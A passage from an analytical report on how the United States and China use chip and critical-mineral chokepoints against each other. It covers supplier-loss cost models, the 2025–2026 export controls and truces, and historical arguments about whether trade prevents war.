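$$P^{1-\sigma} = \sum_k a_k\, p_k^{1-\sigma}$$

Each supplier's share of spending equals its share of this sum. If a supplier with share $s$ disappears and the others keep their prices, a fraction $1-s$ of the sum remains, so the cost rises from $P$ to $P'$:

$$\frac{P'}{P} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{1/(\sigma-1)}$$

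Clayton and colleagues use the same formula but write $\omega$ instead of $s$. When the elasticity is 2, the exponent is 1 and the cost is multiplied by $1/(1-s)$. The table compares this case with the elasticities they use for goods (6) and financial services (1.78).

| Share of the lost supplier | Elasticity 2 | Elasticity 6 | Elasticity 1.78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 1.02 times | 1.1 times |
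| 50% | 2 times | 1.1 times | 2.4 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 1.4 times | 7.9 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 1.6 times | 19 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 2.5 times | 367 times |

The cost rises faster and faster as the share approaches 100 percent, but it depends at least as much on the elasticity. Losing a supplier with 90 percent of the market multiplies the cost by ten at one elasticity and by only 1.6 at another, so market share alone is not enough to judge how much power a country has.

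In Clayton and colleagues' formula, the share is the hegemon's share of a country's imports, so home production can limit the rise in cost. Suppose the elasticity is 2, a country makes half of its supply itself, and the hegemon provides 90 percent of the rest. If home products are as good a substitute as other foreign ones, the hegemon's share of the total is 45 percent and the cost rises by a factor of 1.8. Clayton and colleagues assume that home products are a worse substitute, and with their adjustment the cost rises by a factor of 3.2, still much less than the factor of 10 without home production.

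The formula also assumes that the remaining suppliers can sell any amount at their old prices. Mines and factories already working at full capacity can't, so a cutoff will often do more damage in the first months than the formula implies. Over many years it may do less, because new suppliers enter the market. The figures are for the cost of the input, which may be a tiny part of the cost of the finished product, as with the gases used in chipmaking.

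The steepness of the curve helps countries trying to protect themselves. With an elasticity of 2, reducing a supplier's share from 90 to 80 percent halves the cost of losing that supplier, from ten times the original to five. Reducing the share from 20 to 10 percent lowers the cost only from 1.25 times to 1.11. A country can therefore gain a lot of security by finding a second source for a few critical inputs, without giving up most of its trade.

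Power over third countries isn't zero-sum. If the United States supplies 90 percent of a good and China 10 percent, losing the American supply multiplies the cost by ten, while losing the Chinese supply multiplies it by only 1.1. If China's share grows until each supplies half, losing either supply doubles the cost. The United States then loses much more power than China gains, and buyers are safer overall.

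Using data for 2019, Clayton and colleagues estimated that finance was an important source of American power, while almost all of China's power came from trade in goods. The United States and its allies together often supplied more than 80 or 90 percent of a country's imported financial services. These estimates aren't a good guide to AI, because they combine all goods and non-financial services into one group, which hides China's position in particular minerals. Clayton and colleagues acknowledge this for rare earths. The estimates also leave out Chinese parts inside other countries' exports.

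### When every country protects itself

Each country can reduce its dependence by building its own alternative. Clayton and colleagues show that when many countries do this without coordinating, they can all end up poorer.

Suppose ten countries can use a payment system run by a dominant state, and the system is worth 1 to each country using it for every country that uses it. If all ten use it, it is worth 10 to each. A country can also build its own system, which is worth 4 if all its banks use it but only 1 if they neglect it for the shared one.

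| | Value to each country | Dominant state's gain from each |
|---|---|---|
| Shared system, no demands | 10 | 0 |
| Shared system, unlimited demands | 1 | 9 |
| Each country uses its own system | 4 | 0 |
| Shared system, demands limited to half | 5 | 5 |

Once a country has neglected its own system, the dominant state can demand 9 and leave it with 1. A government that expects this will build its own system and keep its banks off the shared one, because it then gets 4 instead of 1. If all ten governments do this, each gets 4 instead of the available 10, and the dominant state gets nothing. Every country also cuts itself off completely in Clayton and colleagues' simplest model. They call this result stark and expect only a tendency toward it in more realistic conditions.

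When some countries leave, others can follow. Suppose the dominant state takes half of the value, so each of the ten users keeps 5 and prefers to stay. If three leave for some other reason, the system is worth only 7 to each remaining user, who would keep 3.5. The remaining users could get 4 from their own systems, so they leave too. In a 2024 version of the paper, Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop".

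For AI, the argument applies best to inputs that get cheaper or better as more people use them, such as chip designs and the software written for those chips. But where production is needlessly concentrated, as with gallium, duplicating some of it costs little and makes everyone but the dominant supplier safer.

### Why a dominant state might limit itself

The last row of the table illustrates the paper's other main result. If the dominant state can credibly promise to take no more than half, countries keep using its system. Each country then gets 5 instead of 4, and the dominant state gets 5 from each instead of nothing. Even a selfish state may therefore want to limit its own power, because doing so is positive-sum.

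Clayton and colleagues suggest that bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund can help a powerful state persuade other countries that it is safe to depend on that state. In their view, this is part of why such a state supports international rules. This differs from the idea that these bodies simply work for the good of the world.

The promise is hard to keep because, once the other countries have neglected their own systems, the dominant state could break its word and take 9 from each. If they then leave for good, it gets 9 once instead of 5 every year. As in the story of Bill and Rose, the choice depends on $\delta$, here the chance that its dominance will last another year. Keeping the promise is worth $5/(1-\delta)$, which is more than 9 if $\delta$ is above four ninths. The state therefore has more reason to break its promise if it expects to lose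 its dominance soon.

*Zero-Sum and Positive-Sum Competition in AI* suggests that powerful governments may have become less committed to the old rules. According to the paper, China under President Xi and the United States under President Trump have used economic threats on a much larger scale than earlier administrations. This gives other countries more reason to build alternatives, even if neither government has threatened them yet.

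The argument fits relations with third countries better than relations between the two rivals, because it assumes that the dominant state wants something the target can give. A government that withholds advanced chips to slow its rival's military progress doesn't want a concession in return. The rival can't avoid the penalty by complying, so it has a strong reason to build a substitute. If the government promised restraint, it would also defeat the purpose of withholding the chips. The model has only one hegemon, and the paper leaves competition between several for future research.

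### How targets respond

The most common objection to economic pressure is that it leads the target to find ways to do without the supplier. Farrell and Newman write that the Chinese government seriously reconsidered its reliance on foreign chips after the United States first decided to cut off the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE in 2018. President Vladimir Putin said in 2014 that the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on", and after that year's sanctions Russia built its own payment messaging system. The system may have limited the damage when some Russian banks later lost access to SWIFT.

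This objection is strongest where a modest substitute would be enough. If a supplier with 90 percent of a market frightens buyers into moving 10 percent of their purchases elsewhere, it loses half of its power over them by the measure above. But buyers who want a substitute may not have a good one. In 2024, Clayton and colleagues described the Russian system and its Chinese counterpart as still inefficient alternatives. Pressure will probably speed up substitution more in gallium refining, where the methods are well known, than in lithography, where money alone can't quickly buy the missing knowledge.

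Allies may respond too, and Farrell and Newman consider this the greater danger for the United States. European countries have some of the hubs that American pressure relies on and the means to build others. After the dispute over Iran in 2018, European politicians began discussing payment channels outside American control. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are similarly important for chips, so an American threat against one of them could weaken the coalition that makes threats against China effective.

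Companies can also evade restrictions by reselling goods, buying through another country or smuggling. Suppose a government bans sales by a supplier with 90 percent of a market, but smugglers can deliver as much as buyers want at three times the price. With an elasticity of 2, the buyer's cost rises by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{0.1 + 0.9/3} = 2.5$$

instead of ten. The ban still hurts, but it gives the government much less to bargain with than the market share suggests. Evasion is easier with some hubs than others. A payment message has to pass through SWIFT each time, while a chip can change hands many times after it leaves the factory. Large lithography machines are hard to hide and need regular servicing, so their maker keeps some control even after selling them.

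### When both sides have a chokepoint

The United States and China can each cut off something the other needs, which may deter both from doing so. Suppose country A would gain 4 units from cutting off country B, and B would lose 10. If B retaliated, A would lose 8 units and B would lose another 2. If A is sure that B will retaliate, it expects a net loss of 4 and should not cut B off. A should go ahead only if it thinks the chance of retaliation is below one half. B therefore wants a reputation for retaliating, even though retaliating adds to its losses.

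Deterrence weakens if A cares about relative gains. After a cutoff and retaliation, A has lost 4 and B has lost 12. With the earlier formula, $U = V - rR$, A values this outcome at $-4 + 12r$, which is positive when $r$ is above one third. A government that cares enough about its rival's position may start a negative-sum conflict knowing it will lose money.

Timing can also encourage escalation. If B will have a substitute in two years, A may want to use its chokepoint before it becomes worthless. B may expect this and cut A off first, or it may start stockpiling, which A could mistake for preparation for an attack. Neither government knows exactly how large the other's stocks are or how soon its new factories will work. If each thinks it can hold out longer, both may keep retaliating well after their losses exceed anything they could win.

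## Chip controls and mineral controls, 2025–2026

In 2025 the United States and China began using their chokepoints against each other. By December 2026 each had imposed controls that could stop factories or AI projects in the other country, and had suspended some of them. These two years are a messy test of whether mutual dependence restrains rivals, because tariffs, domestic politics and a corporate scandal affected the same decisions.

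The US chip controls began earlier, on 7 October 2022, when the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, computers containing them and equipment for making the chips, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The bureau, which runs the department's export controls, tightened the limits a year later, after Nvidia had designed chips for China that fell just below them. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip for China, the H20.

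China's first countermeasures did limited damage. In December 2024, a day after another round of American controls, it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but some of these materials still reached American buyers through other countries.

### Licences for rare earths

On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced steep new tariffs. Two days later China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. Exports were still allowed, but officials approved licences slowly. Chinese customs recorded 1,238 tonnes of magnet exports in May, 74 percent less than a year earlier, and Ford closed a car plant in Chicago for a week because it had run short of magnets.

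The two governments agreed in Geneva in May to cut their tariffs for 90 days, but American buyers still complained about the licences. At the end of the month the United States stopped sales of chip design software to China. After further talks in London in June, China approved more licences, and in early July the United States let the software sales resume. China's magnet exports more than doubled from May to June.

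Each side won concessions from the other within about three months. The restrictions on magnets caused visible damage sooner than those on software, probably because a car factory needs new magnets every week, while an engineer can keep working for some time with software already installed. Both governments also wanted relief from the tariffs, so it is hard to say how much the restrictions contributed to the concessions.

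### The truce at Busan

The next round began on 29 September 2025, when the Commerce Department extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any company at least half owned by them. This "Affiliates Rule" covered thousands more businesses, many of them Chinese. On 9 October China greatly expanded its own controls and added certain industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, according to *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

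China also announced that it would require licences for some goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. Like helium, rare earths can be indispensable to a product even when they account for very little of its value. The United States had long claimed similar authority over foreign chips made with American technology.

Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff. On 30 October he met President Xi in Busan, South Korea, and they agreed to a truce. China suspended its October rules for a year, and soon afterwards it also suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It also promised to buy 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year. The United States cut its tariffs by ten percentage points and suspended the Affiliates Rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026, according to the notice in the Federal Register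 (2025).

The truce mostly undid the latest round of controls. China still required licences under its April rules, and the American chip controls of 2022 stayed in place. This looks like deterrence, since each government dropped a new measure once the other had shown how it would retaliate. But it also suggests that a government can gain by introducing a measure it is willing to trade away, which would encourage both to keep adding more.

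### Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips

Washington changed its policy on Nvidia's sales several times during the same period.

| Period | American policy | Nvidia's sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | A licence becomes necessary for the H20 | Sales stop, and Nvidia takes a charge of $4.5 billion |
| July to October 2025 | Licences return, and the government asks for 15% of the revenue | About $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October |
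| January to July 2026 | Licences become possible for the stronger H200, with a 25% charge | Almost no deliveries |
| August to October 2026 | No major change | $2.4 billion in Nvidia's third quarter |
| November 2026 | A new rule covers remote access to chips | Nvidia stops shipping |

The H20 chip's return to the Chinese market in July 2025 is the clearest case of one chokepoint being exchanged for another. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said at the time that it was part of the deal with China over magnets. If so, China used its rare earths to loosen a chip control that the United States had justified on national security grounds.

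Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks, and the large orders Nvidia had expected never came.

In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of licence applications. Nvidia had to send the chips through the United States so that the government could collect its 25 percent cut, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

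The conditions in the Federal Register limited China to at most half as many units of a product as American customers received. The seller also had to show that the exports would not take factory capacity away from chips for American users. The quantity limit was an almost pure relative-gains condition, because it was meant to keep American buyers ahead of China in the number of chips received, not only to ensure that the United States gained from a sale.

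China again bought little at first. In July, more buyers had licences, but deliveries were still negligible (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August under Chinese import licences (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). The US reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside mainland China. At the end of August, Nvidia still forecast no data-centre revenue from China (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*).

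Beijing's reluctance to let companies buy Nvidia chips freely makes more sense if it was protecting Chinese chipmakers than if it simply wanted as much computing power as possible. The chipmakers need customers to pay for research and help them find faults, but an AI laboratory choosing between two chips has little reason to consider those needs. China therefore seems to have accepted slower AI progress for a while to depend less on Nvidia later.

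It did not refuse all the chips, however. If an H200 costs about $30,000, sales of $2.4 billion would be some 80,000 chips in one quarter. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping them, although Washington still permitted the sales (Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026)). Her predecessor, Jensen Huang, had resigned a week earlier after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

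### Summits and short extensions

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December. In May they announced a framework for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", which still had no detailed plan six months later. In September, when Xi visited Washington, the two governments extended the truce from 10 November to 10 January 2027. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they were exploring "a bigger deal", according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026).

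US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said in an interview that the governments had earlier agreed to two six-month extensions of the pact, but chose two months because of concerns about compliance (EconoTimes, *Greer says rare-earth shipments must rise for China pact extension*, 2026). China was buying the promised soybeans but only a fraction of the other farm goods it had pledged to buy. The United States had made about half of the tariff cuts due under a reciprocal arrangement called "30 for 30", and China hadn't finished its own cuts.

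Because the truce has a deadline every few months, neither government has to trust the other for long, and either can quickly punish a breach. But companies can't plan factories around a truce that might end in two months, so a manufacturer that needs rare earths for the next ten years has almost as much reason to find another supplier as it would with no truce.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

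Until November 2026, Chinese companies could often rent chips that they weren't allowed to buy. American export rules covered shipping a chip, but the Bureau of Industry and Security had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. The law firm Wiley explains this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore train a model on Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre without bringing any of them to China.

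The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires sellers to get a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. The requirement also covers data centres serving companies that are headquartered elsewhere but have a Chinese ultimate parent. The rule uses the term "super intelligence" for AI because of an order from Trump, but it covers today's ordinary AI chips.

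If a data centre buys chips for another purpose and later starts to provide that much computing power to Chinese companies, its owner or operator also needs a licence. Officials will judge applications case by case. Systems that recommend products or social media posts are exempt.

"Significant" has a numerical definition. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H200 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so the threshold is equivalent to

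$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{1{,}979 \times 8} \approx 758 \text{ chips}$$

Leading developers train models on many tens of thousands of chips, so the rule also covers projects far below the frontier. The limit still applies when an operator divides the work among several data centres and links them to share the load.

The rule also requires licences for sales of advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the Commerce Department thinks chips are especially likely to be diverted from these countries. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. Factories that make advanced chips for designers in restricted countries must presume that the chips are meant for data centres, and the rule gives them fewer ways to show otherwise.

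Under its text, the rule takes effect on publication, which Morrison Foerster dates to 19 November. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from then to get a licence, and some shipments already on their way have 30 days. The Commerce Department dated its press release 15 November and filed the text for public inspection on the 16th. The Associated Press, however, reported that day that the rule had taken effect immediately, in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

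China still has some access to American computing power. Companies can rent less than the threshold or apply for licences, and Greer said Chinese buyers could still buy the chips they had been allowed to buy before. He described the rule as closing loopholes. Beijing promised to retaliate against such restrictions, and Greer said retaliation would be disproportionate.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect. They announced no extension of the truce, and rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025, according to a Reuters report of 21 November, published by AsiaOne as *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Three days later, news came that China had extended its suspension of curbs on gallium and other minerals bound for the United States until January 2027. The suspension had been due to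 end on 27 November (Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026)).

| Date | What happens unless the governments act |
|---|---|
| 10 January 2027 | The truce ends, including China's suspension of its October 2025 controls |
| 27 January 2027 | China's suspension of its curbs on gallium and other minerals ends |
| 17 February 2027 | Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold need an American licence |

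### Countries caught in between

In December 2025 the US State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that want to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to finished models. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were among the first to sign its declaration, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined early in 2026. Together they have capital, ore, chip factories and customers that the United States lacks. But the declaration is not binding, so members can still buy from China if that is cheaper.

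Singapore belongs to Pax Silica and is also one of the five countries subject to the new licence requirement. The United States therefore treats it both as a partner in making the supply chain safer and as a likely route for smuggling. Both views can be reasonable, since a trading hub is useful to lawful traders and smugglers alike. But the Commerce Department says it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion or tighten other export rules for them. Such threats can make a partner comply now, but they also give it a reason to keep other suppliers available.

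In June 2026, the Trump administration directed Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals, including those from allied countries, from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). Anthropic disabled both models worldwide and called the order disproportionate (Stanciuc, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, 2026). American customers also lost access, probably because the company couldn't quickly check every user's nationality.

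Anthropic already refused to sell to companies in China, so the foreign customers who lost access to the models were mostly in friendly countries. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions around the end of the month, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*. The interruption lasted less than three weeks.

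In Keohane and Nye's terms, this exposed the allies' sensitivity more than their vulnerability, since customers could switch to older or competing models. Switching would have been much harder under a longer order that covered every leading American developer. The episode also gave foreign companies a reason to use models they can run on their own servers. Most of the best models of this kind are Chinese, so a measure meant to protect American technology may have helped its main competitor.

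### Deterrence or delay

Mutual chokepoints may have produced the truce. The events of October 2025 support this reading, since the Affiliates Rule and China's wider controls appeared within two weeks of each other and both governments suspended them together. So does a remark Trump made in November 2026. Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, and Trump suggested that Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China. If he was right, fear of China's reaction delayed an American control even during the truce.

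China decided to prolong the minerals suspension just after the United States had tightened its chip rules, which also fits this reading. But deterrence didn't stop the Trump administration from issuing those rules on the day the president left for Asia, and it hasn't restored normal trade in rare earths.

The other reading is that each government is using the truce to end its dependence. The strongest evidence for this in China is the slow approval of H200 imports and the growing share of Chinese-made equipment in the country's chip factories. The Pentagon agreed in July 2025 to buy a stake in MP Materials, a rare-earth producer, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. The company plans to open a large magnet factory in 2028. In February 2026 the US government announced Project Vault, a minerals stockpile funded with about $12 billion in public and private money.

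Both countries are reducing their dependence on foreign suppliers, but so far they have achieved less than they planned, and neither is close to ending that dependence. Refining of most minerals became slightly more concentrated in 2025, and China still relies on foreign machines for most of its chipmaking.

Low rare-earth shipments fit either reading. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, told Reuters that China had learned to fulfil its promises "step by step", which keeps something in reserve for the next dispute. A supplier could also sell just enough to keep foreign factories running, so that they can't build up stocks to protect themselves from a cutoff. American buyers can't easily tell this strategy from slow paperwork, and both push them to look for other suppliers.

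Both readings are probably right, and a small change to an earlier example shows how deterrence can merely delay a cutoff. Country A would gain 4 by cutting off B but lose 8 if B retaliated, so it holds back. Now suppose that during the truce, A's new suppliers reduce that loss by a quarter every year. If B also finds substitutes, a cutoff hurts B less, so A gains less from it.

| Years of truce | A's loss from retaliation | A's gain if B makes no progress | A's gain if B progresses as fast |
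|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 4 | 1.7 |

If B makes no progress in reducing its dependence, the truce holds for two years and breaks down in the third, when A's gain exceeds its loss. If both make progress at the same rate, A never has a reason to attack. Reducing dependence is therefore most dangerous when one country does it much faster than the other. When both succeed, neither can threaten the other much, but they have spent a great deal on duplicate factories and given up some of the gains from trade.

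It isn't clear which country would end its dependence on the other first. The United States could probably replace most Chinese minerals sooner than China could replace the most advanced lithography machines. China may therefore lose its leverage first, which gives Beijing a reason to use it before then. But American companies can rely on new mineral suppliers only if those suppliers stay in business after Chinese prices fall, while Chinese toolmakers have a large home market and a government that has already turned away foreign chips.

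Domestic politics could end the truce before either country is ready. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, an American senator introduced a bill to revoke China's normal trade status, and the House has passed a bill against remote access to chips. Greer expects rare-earth shipments to rise and the truce to continue, but he said an extension depends largely on getting the minerals "in the volume and pace that we need". The two presidents will probably see each other once more before the truce runs out, since Miami hosts the Group of 20 summit in December 2026, less than a month before the deadline.

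## Whether trade ties restrain rival powers

The truce between the United States and China has limited a conflict over trade. An older question is whether trade can keep rivals from going to war. In 1910, four years before the First World War began, the British journalist Norman Angell argued in *The Great Illusion* that conquest was no longer profitable. People often misremember him as saying that war between trading nations had become impossible.

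Angell wrote that modern wealth consists largely of credit and commerce, which a conqueror can't carry home. If a German army looted the Bank of England, the panic would also ruin German banks that did business in London. If Germany annexed a province, the farms and factories would still belong to the people who lived there. He noted that investors paid 96 for the bonds of nearly defenceless Belgium and only 82 for similar German bonds, so a large army didn't seem to make a country's wealth safer. But Angell thought governments could still go to war as long as they mistakenly believed that conquest paid.

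He probably underestimated what a ruthless conqueror can take. Germany extracted huge payments from occupied France in the Second World War. In the First World War it controlled the French iron mines of Longwy-Briey, which German investors had helped to finance (Gartzke and Lupu 2012, *Trading on Preconceptions*). A conqueror can seize ore, oil or farmland more easily than credit or know-how. This difference matters for the argument about Taiwan's chips.

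### How trade might prevent a war

The simplest argument that trade restrains rival powers is that war interrupts trade, so countries that trade more have more to lose by fighting. But even countries that don't trade would usually do better to settle than to fight. Showing that trade makes war less likely therefore requires explaining why governments sometimes fail to settle and how trade changes that. One common explanation for the failure is that neither government knows how strong or determined the other is.

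Suppose countries A and B both claim a territory worth 10. B knows whether it is strong, with a 70 percent chance of winning a war, or weak, with a 30 percent chance. A thinks the two are equally likely. A makes one offer, and B either accepts it or fights. War costs each country $t$ in lost trade, and the example ignores all other costs.

A strong B expects $7 - t$ from a war, so A can guarantee peace by offering that much and keeping $3 + t$. If A offers only $3 - t$, a weak B accepts but a strong B fights. A then keeps $7 + t$ if B is weak and gets $3 - t$ from the war if B is strong, for an average of 5.

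| Trade each would lose | A's result from the generous offer | A's average from the low offer | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 50% |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 50% |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 0% |

A gambles when $t$ is below 2 and plays safe when it is above 2. *Make Trade Not War?* (Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, 2008) reaches a similar conclusion with a more general model. It finds that trade between two countries can make war between them less likely, but that their trade with other countries makes it more likely by replacing some of the trade they would lose. If A and B can replace half of their lost trade this way, a loss of 3 shrinks to 1.5, which is below 2, so A gambles.

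The political scientist James Morrow also objects that a country with a lot to lose may encourage its opponent to push harder. In the border dispute example, if B would lose 5 and A nothing, A can offer B as little as 2 and still be sure of peace. One-sided dependence can prevent a war this way, but only because the dependent country gives in to the kind of economic power Hirschman described.

The trade lost in a war may also be smaller than it looks. In *Wartime Commercial Policy and Trade between Enemies*, Grinberg (2021) found that states often have good reasons to keep trading with countries they are fighting, especially when their economies are closely linked. She concludes that trade is unlikely to deter a war between the United States and China. However, advanced chips are among the first goods a government would stop selling to an enemy.

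Economic ties can also help governments learn how determined an opponent is. Gartzke, Li and Boehmer, in *Investing in the Peace* (2001), argue that a government can show its resolve by damaging a valuable economic relationship instead of moving troops. If B cuts off trade that its own companies need, A may conclude that B is strong and make the generous offer. The signal works only if B accepts more damage than a bluffing government would. The chip and mineral controls of 2025 may have worked partly this way, because each government learned how much economic damage the other would accept.

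People who profit from trade may press their government to keep the peace. In 1911 France sent 15,000 troops to the Moroccan city of Fez, and Germany responded by sending a gunboat to the port of Agadir. French lenders then withdrew short-term loans from Berlin, the stock exchange fell heavily, and German financiers demanded an end to the crisis. The historian L.C.F. Turner, whom Gartzke and Lupu cite, lists this financial pressure as one of three reasons Germany backed down, along with the weakness of its navy and the lack of Austrian or Russian interest in Morocco, so it is unclear how much the financial pressure mattered. Other groups gain from bad relations. Chinese chipmakers, for example, benefit when Nvidia can't sell to their customers.

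### Europe in 1914

The First World War is the standard counterexample to the idea that trade promotes peace. In the years before the war, total trade equaled about 38 percent of national income in Germany, 52 percent in Britain and 54 percent in France. The table gives each country's trade with the other as a share of its total trade in 1913, from data that Gartzke and Lupu compiled.

| Pair | First country's share | Second country's share |
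|---|---|---|
| Britain and Germany | 10.0% | 11.8% |
| France and Germany | 11.7% | 7.0% |
| Germany and Russia | 13.5% | 45.5% |
| Germany and Austria-Hungary | 9.3% | 37.0% |
| Austria-Hungary and Russia | 4.2% | 3.5% |

Anglo-German trade was worth about 5 percent of Britain's national income and 4.5 percent of Germany's. China supplied 9.3 percent of American imports in 2025, which was close to Germany's share of British trade in 1913.

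Many scholars, including Waltz, conclude that economic ties failed to prevent war because governments put security first. Others defend the liberal view by arguing that leaders underestimated the cost of a long war, or that trade restrains only democracies and Germany was not democratic enough.

Gartzke and Lupu object to how both camps use the example of 1914. One war does not disprove a theory that trade makes war less likely, and choosing 1914 because war broke out is like judging seat belts only by fatal crashes. They looked instead at the crises between 1871 and 1913. Britain and France nearly fought over Siam in 1893 and over Fashoda, in East Africa, in 1898. In 1904 the Russian navy mistook British fishing boats for Japanese warships and fired on them. France and Germany had two crises over Morocco. The powers involved traded heavily with each other, and none of these crises led to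 war between them.

In south-eastern Europe, where countries traded much less with each other, there were wars in the 1870s, 1885, 1897, 1912 and 1913. The First World War also began there, between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, which had once traded much more with each other. In 1906 Austria-Hungary stopped buying Serbian livestock to punish Serbia for its trade policy, and Serbia found other customers. This "Pig War" ended Serbia's economic dependence on Austria-Hungary and left both countries with much less to lose by fighting.

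Gartzke and Lupu attribute the spread of the war to alliances. Germany and Russia had kept earlier Balkan crises local by holding back support for their allies. But each time one of them backed down, its promises became less believable, so Germany tied itself more closely to Austria-Hungary, and Russia to Serbia. The two were then playing a game of chicken. Both governments knew how damaging a general war would be, so each expected the other to give way. Trade may therefore have made them overconfident.

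This account explains where the war started better than why it spread. Germany and Russia traded more with each other than any other pair in the data, and Russia did almost half its trade with Germany, yet they went to war within days of the Austrian attack on Serbia. Alliances may have overridden the restraint from trade, which would make that restraint less useful when it matters most. The earlier crises also mostly concerned colonies, and a government may back down over Morocco more readily than over the survival of an ally. Gartzke and Lupu accept that their evidence is a correlation and does not prove that trade kept the earlier crises from becoming wars.

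A third explanation is that leaders feared losing trade. Tariffs between Germany and Russia were rising before the war. Germany needed imported food and raw materials, and its rivals had large empires they could close to German trade. On this view, high trade in 1913 could have been a reason to fight if German leaders thought it wouldn't last.

### Why expected trade may matter more than present trade

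The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that a country has good reason to stay at peace while it expects to keep its markets and suppliers, but that if it depends on trade and expects to lose it, it may decide to fight while it is still strong enough. *When Trade Leads to War* (Copeland, 2022) applies this argument to China and Russia.

Copeland uses a country that would produce 100 without trade. With trade it produces 110, but if a partner later cuts it off, it falls to 85, because its industries have come to rely on foreign supplies. It therefore has 25 at stake, not just the 10 it gained. If $q$ is the chance that trade continues, peace is worth

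$$110q + 85(1-q) = 85 + 25q$$

Suppose the country thinks a war would leave it with 95. It should stay at peace if $q$ is above 0.4 and consider war if $q$ is lower, even though current trade is the same in both cases. This could explain why studies of current trade levels disagree.

In *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016), three political scientists discuss Copeland's 2015 book with him. Patrick Shea objects that a country that loses its trade can rebuild its old industries and return to its starting level of 100. Copeland replies that its rivals may have grown to 115 or 130 by then. His argument therefore depends on relative gains, which is why he considers himself a realist. Benjamin Fordham instead thinks Copeland has improved the liberal argument by measuring the cost of lost trade in terms of future trade.

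Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 fits the theory well. Japan had few raw materials, and during the 1930s it saw the United States, Britain and France closing their markets. It tried to secure its own supplies by expanding in China, which led to further restrictions. In the summer of 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil supply. Japan tried three rounds of diplomacy to restore it, and moved decisively towards war only in late November, after these had failed. Theories in which a leading power attacks a rival that is catching up do not explain this case well, because it was Japan that attacked, as Bonfatti and O'Rourke (2014) point out in *Growth, Import Dependence and War*.

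Even here, the theory doesn't show that restoring trade would have kept the peace. By Copeland's account, Japan would have used American oil to attack the Soviet Union. President Franklin Roosevelt kept the embargo because he wanted the Soviet army free to fight Hitler. Trade expectations help explain whom Japan attacked, but Japan would probably have attacked someone even if the United States had restored trade.

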